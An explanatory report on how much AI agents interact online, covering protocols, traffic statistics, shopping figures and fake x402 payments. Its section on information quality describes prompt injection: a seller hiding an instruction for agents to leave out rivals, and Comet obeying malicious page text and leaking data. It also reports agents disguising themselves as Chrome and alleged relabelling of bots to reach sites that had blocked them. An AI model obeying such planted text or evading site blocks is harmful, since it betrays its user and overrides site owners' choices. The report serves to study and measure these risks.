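# Agent-to-agent interaction on the internet: how much there is, what it is used for, and its effects on information quality

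## What counts as agent-to-agent interaction

Agent-to-agent interaction on the internet happens when AI systems working for different people or firms deal with each other, or when one such system reads and uses what another wrote. An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) and takes several steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a browser or a payment account. Companies now sell agents to the general public. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, attributes an unprecedented amount of shopping by agents to the sudden popularity of two of them, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

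The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* describes a shift from an internet that runs mainly on human decisions to one where machines interact with each other. The extent of that shift and its effect on the information people find online are hard to measure, partly because "agent" has different meanings in traffic logs, company announcements and research papers.

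### Agents, bots, crawlers and chatbots

A bot is any program that sends requests to websites. Most bots are not AI agents. For example, a bot may be a script that checks a ticket page every minute or software that tests whether a server is running. A crawler is a bot that copies pages in bulk, for a search index or for training a model. A chatbot replies to a person in conversation. It may run on the same language model as an agent, but in its simplest form it only produces text and leaves any further action to the person.

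Chatbots and agents are hard to tell apart because a single product can be both, and researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and required each to meet four criteria. The system had to do most of a task alone, turning to the user only for critical decisions. It had to pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls by itself. It had to be able to change something outside the conversation, which required write access to a computer. It also had to handle vague instructions and more than one narrow kind of job.

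Ordinary web search inside a chatbot would probably fail the third test, because it mostly retrieves and summarises. It still matters here because some of the documents it uses were written by other language models. Services such as ChatGPT search and Google's AI Overviews, called answer engines, search the web and reply with a written answer and citations. They choose the documents to base an answer on in a step called retrieval.

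The categories are even harder to tell apart from a website's side. A program normally identifies its software type by sending a short label, the user-agent string, with each request. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents had published stable labels and network addresses that a site could check. Six used labels resembling the Chrome browser's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Sites can also post a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that bots should leave alone, but it was designed for crawlers, and agents acting for a user often ignore it. These problems make any estimate of how much web traffic comes from agents less reliable.

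### Direct and indirect interaction

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Direct interaction is an exchange of messages, offers or payments between two agents with different principals. In a simple case, a buyer's agent offers €180 for a used bicycle, the seller's agent replies with €210, and they settle on €195.

In indirect interaction, an agent uses content that another AI system produced, without the two exchanging messages. For example, someone asks an answer engine which dehumidifier suits a damp cellar, and the engine cites a buying guide that a language model wrote. The guide's publisher may never learn that the engine cited it. Both kinds of interaction can happen on the same site, such as Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where an agent interacts directly when it replies to another agent and indirectly when it only reads old posts.

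Direct interaction leaves more evidence than indirect interaction. Payments and messages leave records, though the companies that hold them may not want to publish them. Indirect interaction is harder to trace because a web page rarely carries a reliable mark of who or what wrote it. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default. Only three supported watermarks in the media they generate.

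Teams of sub-agents fall outside both definitions. Many products split one job among several agents. For example, a lead agent may assign searching to one and checking to another. These agents may exchange many messages, but they all serve the same principal and have no separate interests to bargain for.

Counts of agent-to-agent interaction include teams of agents within a single firm because these teams use the same software as agents from different firms. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announces tools that let developers call other people's agents or host their own. A firm can therefore use the same messages to link its purchasing agent to its own warehouse agent or to a supplier's agent. Download figures and lists of supporting companies cannot distinguish internal from external use.

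Some cases are hard to classify even with full information. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, can hand a long-running task to an agent inside another company's app. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with such assistants so that users can start calls or send messages through them, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The two agents have different makers but the same user. Whether this counts as direct interaction, as defined here, depends on whom the app's agent serves when Tencent's interests conflict with the user's.

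Agent-to-agent interaction predates language models. In 1996 Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab presented Kasbah, a web marketplace in which a user created a selling agent by setting a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a date to sell by. The agent then looked for a buyer's agent that would meet its asking price, which it lowered over time along a curve the user had picked. Kasbah's agents followed fixed rules and processed no ordinary language. By the end of the 2000s, trading programs accounted for most of the volume in US shares, often trading with other programs. Worry about machine-made content also predates ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. The "dead internet theory", the belief that bots produce most of what people see online, grew out of anonymous forums and got its name from a long post on one of them, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, in January 2021. The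 post's author dated the internet's death to 2016 or 2017 and blamed a deliberate campaign of manipulation, without good evidence. People now often use the name for the milder, testable claim that machine text is crowding out human text.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a café owner tells her agent to buy 20 kilograms of coffee beans for no more than €300, and a roaster has an agent that takes orders. The two agents could communicate using Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025. A2A is a protocol, a shared set of rules for the form and order of messages. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains it for developers.

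In the first step, discovery, the café's agent fetches a small file called the agent card from a fixed location on the roaster's website. The card lists who runs the roaster's agent, what it can do, where to send requests and how to log in. Other agents use the card's list of skills to choose where to send work, and Ghumare compares the examples in that list to product copy. A seller therefore has a commercial reason to write the card for machine readers.

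The two sides then need to identify each other. The roaster can sign its card cryptographically so that the café's agent can check where the card came from. It is harder for the roaster to check that the agent has a real customer behind it and permission to spend her money. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, points out that today's login systems are designed for a human who is present. Services lack a reliable common way to verify who authorised an action, under what conditions and up to what limit. The alliance set up a working group on this in April 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing each web request so that a site could confirm which product sent it. It was the only one of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index to do so. The signature identifies the software but does not show whether a customer authorised the purchase.

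The café's agent then sends its request as a message, in plain text or structured data. The roaster's agent opens a task, gives it an identifier and reports its state, such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". If the order does not specify the roast, the roaster's agent changes the state to "input required" and waits for an answer. The café's agent has no access to the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. The roaster's agent may check stock by querying the roaster's own database through a different protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to a tool.

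The roaster's agent then offers 20 kilograms at €15.50 per kilogram, or €310 in total. The café's agent counters with €290, and they agree on €298. A2A standardises the format of these messages but sets no rules for reaching a price. It defines four things: the card, the task, the message and the finished product of a task. How well each side bargains depends on its language model and its principal's instructions.

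Payments need further rules, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which provides evidence that the buyer authorised the purchase. The FIDO Alliance reports that version 0.2 added "Human Not Present" payments, in which an agent buys on instructions the buyer approved in advance. The café owner could set her €300 limit in the morning, and the agent could place the order while she is asleep.

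Another protocol, x402, puts the request for payment into ordinary web traffic and is named after the web's code 402, "Payment Required". According to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*, the web's specification reserved that code in 1991, but it went unused because card fees ruled out payments under a dollar. Under x402, a seller's server answers a request with the code, a price and the kinds of payment it accepts. The buyer's agent pays and resends the request with proof of payment. This suits very small purchases, and Roberts imagines agents negotiating whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents.

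Agents can also interact without using any of these protocols. The browser agents in Staufer and colleagues' index click, type and move between pages, much as a person does. If such an agent types a question into a shop's chat window and another AI agent runs that window, the two can negotiate in plain English, and the format of their messages would not show that both sides were machines.

### Where the protocols stand in late 2026

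MCP is the most widely used of the protocols above but the least informative about agents dealing with agents. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation (SiliconANGLE, *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements*, 2026). When the maintainers announced the July version on the project's blog, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version makes each request self-contained, so any available server can handle it. By August, tool calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*, 2026).

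That enormous growth is in agents' use of tools. Download counts also include automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same package. Some press coverage blurs the difference between tool use and agent-to-agent interaction, and Roberts himself calls MCP an agent-to-agent protocol. That label can be accurate, because a tool may have another agent behind it, but an MCP call alone is not evidence of a second agent.

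A2A is the protocol built for communication between agents. Google donated it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, IBM's rival protocol merged into it that August, and the first stable version appeared in March 2026. It joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The foundation, which promotes A2A, cites more than 150 supporting organisations and production use in supply chains, finance and mobile phones, but the number of supporters doesn't measure how many messages pass between agents with different principals. The best independent figures are from the end of 2025, when Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of their 30 agents and A2A support in only 6, all of them business platforms. A2A's share may well have risen since its stable release.

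Payment standards are less settled. In April 2026 Google handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a companion framework for recording what a user authorised. The alliance's members have yet to turn the two into common specifications. That month Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two standards competing for payments between machines. By its formal launch in July, the x402 Foundation had 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the x402 Foundation, says the protocol will support both cards and stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, since there probably won't be one.

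Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts in October that the industry had recently expected agent commerce to be built on technical protocols such as MCP, and that mass-market personal agents had already made this assumption outdated. Lambert has a product to sell to those agents' users, but if he is right, counts of protocol traffic could miss a good part of what agents do.

### Information quality and prompt injection

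"Information quality" here covers three separate properties. Accuracy is whether a statement is true. Diversity is how much the available content varies in which facts it includes, which views it presents and how it is worded. Traceability is whether a reader can follow a claim back to an independent source, meaning one that established the claim itself instead of copying it.

Accuracy, diversity and independent confirmation can change in different directions. Suppose a hundred machine-written travel pages give a museum's opening hours, all copied from one earlier page. If that page was right, the hundred are accurate, but they add no diversity or confirmation. If it was wrong, an answer engine that checks several of them will find the same wrong hours on each. A forum where visitors post conflicting memories of the hours would do worse on accuracy but better on the other two. Evidence about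 the accuracy of machine-written text therefore covers only part of its effect on information quality.

Prompt injection is a more deliberate problem, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and words it so that the agent takes it as an instruction. The attack works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. A seller might hide a line on a product page telling agents to leave out cheaper rivals, or include the same line in an offer during a negotiation.

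Staufer and colleagues describe weaknesses of this kind in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. In 2025, security researchers showed that Comet could follow malicious text on a web page as commands, and that specially made links could extract data from services the user had connected. Seven of the 30 agents in the index had documented defences against prompt injection. A page can carry such an attack even if every sentence visible to a human visitor is true, so checking the page for accuracy would not reveal how it affects an agent's answer.

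## Traffic logs: how much web traffic comes from AI agents

Detectable AI agents accounted for less than 1% of web traffic at the end of 2025, while bots of all kinds requested more web pages than people did. Both estimates come from security and network companies that screen visitors to their customers' websites. One of them, Cloudflare, has more than 20% of the web behind its network (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). These companies have unusually good data, but large bot numbers help their business because they sell bot detection, and Cloudflare also sells tools for charging crawlers.

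### How a network company labels a request

Cloudflare gives each request a bot score from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, 1 means the request was automated, 2 to 29 means it was likely automated, and 30 to 99 means it likely came from a human.

When a program requests a page and claims to be the Chrome browser, Cloudflare first compares the request with a database of known bot fingerprints, which are combinations of technical details typical of particular software. A confident match gets a score of 1. Otherwise, a machine-learning model usually sets the score by estimating the probability that the visitor is human, based on the request's headers (lines of information sent with each request), the session so far and signals from the browser. Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines* gives the chance of solving a challenge as an example of what the model predicts. The site can also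 run an invisible script that looks for headless browsers, which software controls without a visible window. A cookie lets Cloudflare judge a visitor's requests together, so one odd request is less likely to make a person look like a bot.

The score separates people from software but doesn't distinguish AI agents from other bots. A script that checks ticket prices and an agent that buys the tickets could both score 1. To identify the kind of bot, companies rely heavily on its user-agent string and the network it connects from. Totals for AI agents therefore mostly cover agents that identify themselves, while totals for all bots can include many that don't.

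### Whether bots outnumber people

On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had exceeded human traffic for the first time. Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of requests for web pages to bots (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*).

The figure covers every kind of bot, including search crawlers and programs that check whether a site is up, but several headlines wrongly attributed it to AI agents. *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026) attributed 57.4% of all web traffic to "agentic bots", and the headline of Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) attributed the 57.5% share to agentic AI. Prince's post made this mistake easy to make by giving the growth of agent traffic as the reason bots had moved ahead. Weiss and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, also used "agent traffic" to mean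 all non-human traffic.

From July to September 2026, only 3.66% of AI crawling was visits that a bot made in response to a user's request, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses data from Cloudflare Radar. That category includes ordinary chatbot searches as well as visits by agents. Almost half of AI crawling was for training models.

People also make more requests than bots when the count includes images, scripts and all other files. On that measure, TechnologyChecker puts bots at 35.5% of requests from July to September 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. Bots' share is probably lower on this measure than for page requests because a person's browser fetches many files to display one page, while a bot collecting only text can skip most of them. If a bot and a person each open one page, and the person's browser also loads nine images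 and scripts, the bot makes half of the page requests but only one in eleven of all requests. Page requests are therefore the better measure of who is reading text online. *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) reports that bots made 30.5% of all requests but more than half of page requests in the first quarter of 2026.

Prince's "first time" is also doubtful. Cloudflare's (2025) review of that year's page requests found that bots other than Googlebot and AI bots made half of them at the start of the year, seven percentage points more than people did. This lead grew to 25 points in early June, then shrank. On December 2, people made 47% of page requests, so bots of all kinds still made more than half. Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013) had already found that bots made most of 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites.

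Thales, the French technology group that now owns Imperva, publishes a yearly report on bots. Thales (2026) attributed 53% of traffic in 2025 to bots, with 40% from "bad bots" and 13% from harmless ones. The report describes 2025 as the second year in a row with a bot majority, which means bots overtook people in 2024, although Osmonbekov wrote that Thales dates this to 2023. The report's yearly chart puts people at 50% of traffic in 2023 and 49% in 2024. The same chart shows the human share rising from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019 before it fell, which contradicts Thales's description of a steady decline in human traffic.

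| Source | Period | What it counted | Share from bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, reported by Osmonbekov | June 2026 | Requests for web pages | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare, compiled by TechnologyChecker | July–September 2026 | Requests for all kinds of files | 35.5% |
| Thales | 2025 | Traffic that Thales observed | 53% |
| Imperva | 2013 | Visits to 20,000 sites | 61.5% |

TechnologyChecker says Thales's figure is high because its customers buy protection for login pages, checkouts and similar services where bots concentrate. Cloudflare's network is broader, but it also covers only the company's customers, so neither sample is the whole web.

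None of these percentages measures how many people or agents are online, because one errand can produce many requests. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the IBM engineer Sandi Besen points out that a single question to a research agent may set off 20 searches. The bots' share can therefore rise even if nobody spends less time on the web. Many requests also fail. From July to September 2026, 37% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare recorded returned the class of error codes that covers refusals and missing pages.

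### The agents' share

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) has the most detailed figures on agents. It covers more than a quadrillion interactions with the company's customers' sites and services in 2025. Automated traffic grew 23.5% that year, while human traffic grew 3.1%. AI-driven traffic, one part of automated traffic, nearly tripled between January and December.

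Training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic over the year. Scrapers, which fetch information such as prices or news for immediate use, made up another 31.9%. That leaves about 0.6% for AI agents and browsers with built-in agents. Their share reached 1.7% by December.

HUMAN seems to count some search traffic as "training". Its figures for individual bots add up to the training share of about 67.5% only if they include OAI-SearchBot, which produced 19.5% of AI-driven traffic and which Cloudflare describes as serving ChatGPT's search features. The share of AI traffic that feeds answer engines may therefore be closer to half than to a third. This matters for indirect interaction because answer engines are among the main systems that read machine-written pages.

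Press coverage has focused on the 7,851% growth in agent traffic in a year, which is roughly an 80-fold increase. If agents had started with 0.01% of all traffic, that increase would have brought them to 0.8%, assuming total traffic stayed the same. HUMAN Security cautions that the 2024 volume was very low. The rise is real, but it mostly reflects how few people were using such products a year earlier.

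HUMAN's report gives agents' share of AI-driven traffic, 1.7%, but not their share of all traffic. The company's chief executive, Stu Solomon, said in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) that about half of the traffic it sees comes from machines. Even if AI drove all of that half, agents would have made up only 0.85% of the total. The true share was probably far lower. AI bots other than Googlebot averaged 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, and 1.7% of that is about 0.07%. This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' data. Solomon also told MediaPost that "about 2%" of online traffic was agentic, but he appears to have applied the report's 1.7% to all traffic instead of AI-driven traffic.

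AI agents' share of traffic also appears small in Cloudflare's data. According to Weiss, they produced 0.16% of the traffic from verified bots in the first quarter of 2026. Verified bots are those whose identity Cloudflare had confirmed, so the figure excludes unverified agents.

All these measurements predate the autumn of 2026, when Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots brought shopping agents to a mass market. Agents' share of traffic has probably risen a good deal since. Cloudflare's total for July to September doesn't show by how much, because it combines agents with all other bots.

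In HUMAN's logs, product and search pages received 77% of agent traffic, account pages 8.8% and checkout pages 2.3%. HUMAN treats the checkout visits as evidence that agents now complete purchases by themselves. Some surely do, but an agent can visit a checkout page without completing a purchase, and the person may have taken over to pay.

### Errors in both directions

Detection systems miss some agents and mistake some people for bots. The hardest agents to detect are browsers that run on the user's own computer, because they can share the user's home connection, cookies and logged-in accounts. Staufer and colleagues found that some also use Chrome-like labels. A Chrome label is weak evidence that a visitor is human. TechnologyChecker found that 78.6% of bot requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026 had one, compared with 68.3% of requests from people.

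Thales says its analysis of AI traffic covers only AI systems that declare themselves or that it can detect. It believes that much more AI traffic goes undetected, but gives no estimate. Some AI traffic does go undetected, but Thales sells products to find it, so its claim about the amount needs better evidence than the iceberg diagram it provides.

Other bots falsely claim to be AI systems. HUMAN Security compared the names bots gave with their behaviour and network, and found that many requests labelled as ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity came from other sources. Attackers copy these names because some sites let well-known AI crawlers through. A count based on the names will include these impostors and miss agents that present themselves as Chrome.

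Whether a company labels its bots accurately can be disputed. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of changing its bots' labels and network routes to reach sites that had blocked them, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Tech Times reported that Perplexity rejected the analysis and called it a publicity stunt.

Detection systems can mistake enough people for bots to change which group appears to be the majority. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly gave 7% to 15% of real traffic a "soft block", an obstacle short of a complete ban. Cloudflare's error rate may be quite different. But if people and bots each made half of all requests, a detector that caught every bot and misread 7% of the human requests would report 53.5% bots and 46.5% people. Missed bots can just as easily hide a real bot majority.

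The classification also changes over time. On September 24, 2026, the bots' share of all requests on Cloudflare's network jumped by about two percentage points, and it averaged 39.6% for the rest of the month. TechnologyChecker found the jump on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and suspects a change in labelling rather than behaviour. That seems right, since traffic in unrelated countries rarely shifts on the same day. Cloudflare retrains its detection model frequently and warns customers that scores can change as a result. The September figure of 36.2% is therefore provisional, and small monthly changes may not reflect real changes in traffic.

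### Fingerprinting and signed requests

Fingerprinting tries to identify an agent from traces it leaves unintentionally. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website for this purpose and sent six agents to it, 30 times each. They also recorded visits by 30 people and three conventional crawlers. The pages contained small tests, such as a button that appeared only when the mouse pointer moved over a panel, or a confirmation that arrived after a delay.

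The researchers collected four kinds of evidence: the timing of requests, how each visitor set up an encrypted connection, the request headers, and behaviour on the page. Some agents were recognisable from their headers. In 89% of its requests, an agent called Browser Use sent a combination of header values that no real browser would produce. Others were recognisable from how they filled in forms. Skyvern put text straight into the fields without pressing any keys.

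A classifier trained on behaviour identified every agent and every person correctly. Accuracy was 82% with header data alone and 77% with connection data alone. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked nearly identical at the network level, and the classifier could not identify Gemini from either kind of network data. Behaviour takes time to observe, so an agent that reads one page and leaves might never provide enough evidence. After three requests, the combined system scored just over 60% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

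The perfect score comes from a small test under controlled conditions. The detector made no errors on 30 people, but its true error rate for people could still be as high as about 10%. Even a much lower rate would matter because agents are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 visits came from agents, a detector that found all 100 but also flagged 1% of the other visits would raise 999 false alarms, so about nine in ten flagged visits would not be from agents. Kang and colleagues show that agents leave distinctive traces, but their experiment can't show how accurately a detector would count agents across the web.

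Signed requests avoid this guesswork when an agent's maker cooperates. Under Web Bot Auth, a standard that Cloudflare promotes, the maker signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the site checks the signature against a matching public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Cloudflare has a separate category, "signed agents", for agents that identify themselves this way and act under an end user's control.

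The signing scheme can't detect an agent that omits the signature and claims to be Chrome. Developers have a reason to keep their agents unidentified, because sites often block bots. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday errands on 144 live platforms and found that anti-bot and verification systems frequently blocked them. Signing will probably spread only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

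Better identification of bots can distort the traffic trend. Anthropic's share of verified-bot requests rose from below 2.6% in May 2026 to 12.7% in June. TechnologyChecker thinks this happened because Cloudflare started verifying Claude-User, the bot that fetches pages for Claude's users. If so, much of that traffic already existed in May but was counted in another category. As more agents sign their requests, similar jumps will look like sudden growth.

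### What is at the other end

The main limit of traffic logs is that, even with perfect detection, they can show that an agent reached a site but not whether it dealt with another agent there. In the earlier example of the café owner's agent ordering coffee beans, the roaster's log would contain much the same automated requests whether an AI agent or a fixed ordering program handled the sale for the roaster.

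Indirect interaction is just as hard to find in these records. An agent's request for a buying guide looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote the guide. Estimating how often agents read machine-written text requires sampling the pages themselves, ideally the ones agents choose, since those may differ from the web as a whole.

Logs can miss direct interaction between agents when both work inside one company's platform, because their messages may never cross a network that Cloudflare, Thales or HUMAN monitors. We therefore can't work out the number of agent-to-agent exchanges from the fact that bots make most page requests. A marketplace or payment company that deals with both sides is in a much better position to count these exchanges.

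## Company records and surveys: what agents are used for

Software development is the largest recorded use of AI agents, and agents doing this work deal mostly with files, programs and web services rather than with other agents. Shopping by agents grew very quickly in the autumn of 2026 but was still a tiny part of online sales. Both findings come from companies that run language models, process payments or screen orders for fraud. Unlike most traffic logs, their records show what an agent was doing, but each company sees only its own customers and often only one side of an exchange.

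### Advertised and recorded uses

Developers advertise agents most often for research. Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, developers promoted 12 for finding and summarising information, 11 for automating office work in areas such as sales and support, and 7 for operating websites, for example to fill in forms or book tickets. The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, so it doesn't measure how customers use the agents.

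Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who use Anthropic's model, Claude, through a programming interface (API). A tool call is a single action, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each had a few percent at most.

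Software is missing from the top of the advertised uses partly because Staufer and colleagues left out agents that only write code. Counting tool calls, by contrast, overstates software's share of jobs. If one agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug and another makes 5 to reserve a table, each has done one job, but the bug fix accounts for 98% of the calls. Software's share of jobs is therefore probably well below half.

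The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before Muse and Dots existed. Coding by agents has kept growing since. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. It reported that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Software work, customer service and email

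A coding agent mostly reads files, runs commands and sends requests to other programs. Anthropic can see this because each tool call names the tool and includes the surrounding conversation. Anthropic's study defines tools to include sending messages to other agents, but it doesn't report how many such messages were sent. The records also don't show whether a tool relies on another agent.

In customer service, agents usually deal with a person who has a question. Anthropic found agents sorting customers' requests with little human direction. Customers may not know they are dealing with a machine, and Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave it to the businesses that use them to disclose the AI.

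The business knows much less about who is asking. A personal agent can use the shop's chat window just as its user would, so both companies may fail to notice that two agents are talking. No company seems to have published a count of such conversations.

Agent-to-agent contact is also hard to identify in email. Anthropic's sample includes agents that send meeting reminders and agents that watch an inbox for urgent messages, both with little supervision. OpenAI's Dots can also send email and connect to the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026). The recipient is normally a person's account, but another agent may read the message first and draft the reply. An email shows which account sent it but not whether an agent wrote it, and both people may see only the final calendar invitation.

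Messages to outsiders were probably a small part of what Anthropic sampled, since only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible and the study's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure for human involvement is likely to be lower. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, so some of the cryptocurrency trades in the sample may never have happened.

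### Research and shopping

Agents doing research or comparing prices usually interact with ordinary websites. In HUMAN Security's logs, most agent traffic went to product and search pages, which supports this. Some of those pages may be machine-written, which would make visits to them indirect interaction, but the logs don't show which pages are.

People are much more willing to let AI help them shop than to let it pay. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that commercetools, a shop-software company, recorded four times as many visits from shopping agents in the week around Black Friday as a month earlier, mostly from personal agents. Such counts can obscure the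 difference between browsing and buying, because an agent that compares ten shops and buys nothing still adds ten visits.

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can do both jobs. Dots are part of ChatGPT and can browse, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. In December 2026 OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI tests its agents on errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Muse is free. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*), but many of them may never have let Muse buy anything.

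The best figure for actual purchases comes from Stripe, a payment processor whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to people's money. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that agents placed $20 million of orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in total over the same period in 2025. If the 2026 total was similar, agents accounted for about 0.05% of it. Stripe may have missed agents that typed a card number into an ordinary checkout page, but even if it missed nine-tenths of agents' spending, their share would be about 0.5%.

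*Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counted 197 times as many orders from agents in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Forter gives neither the number of agent orders nor their share of the $9.9 billion it approved that week. If there were 100 in the earlier period, there were 19,700 in the later one, which would be trivial for a network of that size. The two companies' figures are compatible, although Forter's looks far more impressive, and Stripe's is more useful because it has a dollar amount.

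Sales may be low for reasons other than weak demand. Muse was only about three months old, and Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, told the *New York Times* that people who shop this way seem to come back. Retailers also control agents' access. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes a split among retailers, with Amazon blocking outside agents.

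### Why an agent's purchase looks like a person's

Most shopping agents buy through the same web pages as people. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday went through the shop's ordinary pages. The other 20% went through a commerce protocol, a separate channel in which the shop's system passes its checkout to the agent. In early September, 85% had gone through a protocol. Forter first detected Muse later that month, and by Black Friday Muse was placing 53% of agent orders, all through shops' ordinary pages. This fits the remark by Mastercard's Jorn Lambert that personal agents had overtaken the industry's plans for protocols.

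Suppose a woman asks Muse to buy running shoes. The agent opens the shop's site, puts a pair in the basket, types in her name, address and card details, and pays. The shop's order record then holds her name, address, card and the price, just as if she had placed the order herself, and it doesn't have to mention Muse. Her bank receives a request from the shop for an online card payment, and that request doesn't have to mention Muse either.

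A shop's accounts record only the order, so any evidence that an agent placed it is in the record of the visit to the shop's website. *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer. Its requests may therefore come from a data centre. Fraud-screening firms look for such signs, with the same risk of error as bot detectors.

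An order that arrives through a protocol is easier to label because it comes in through a separate channel, so the shop knows that ChatGPT placed it. But ChatGPT is still dealing with the shop's checkout software, which follows fixed rules and doesn't bargain. Nearly all the agent purchases in Forter's and Stripe's figures therefore probably involve only one agent.

Many purchases are also made partly by an agent and partly by a person. An agent can find a product and leave the payment to its user, in which case the payment company sees an ordinary customer. ChatGPT Agent, for example, asks for the user's approval at checkout. Companies that publish totals could reasonably differ on whether to count such purchases as made by agents.

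### How much x402 volume is real trade

Payments through x402, the protocol that attaches a small payment to a web request, settle on public blockchains, so anyone can count them. The sellers are mostly web services, so genuine x402 trade is mostly agents paying for tools. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* lists web scraping (one cent per query), browser sessions, image generation and sales leads.

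The most careful measurement, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. The number of payments is very easy to inflate. An intermediary called a facilitator posts each payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee, so someone with two wallets can pay themselves millions of times at almost no cost. The paper calculates that facilitators paid about $356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million payments.

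Ling and colleagues looked for fake trade by tracing where the money came from and where it went. They linked wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses, then checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the linked group. The usual signs of fake trade don't help much with agent payments. Identical tiny payments at regular intervals would look suspicious on a stock exchange, but a real agent paying a tenth of a cent per data request produces the same pattern.

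They classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. These payments made up 54.1% of the total value. Most of them date from November 2025, when three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of each other.

Another 63.8% of payments stayed within linked groups of wallets that some money left. In the largest such group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to one central wallet, which returned 98.3% of what it received to the funder. The remaining 15% went to wallets outside any group the researchers could identify.

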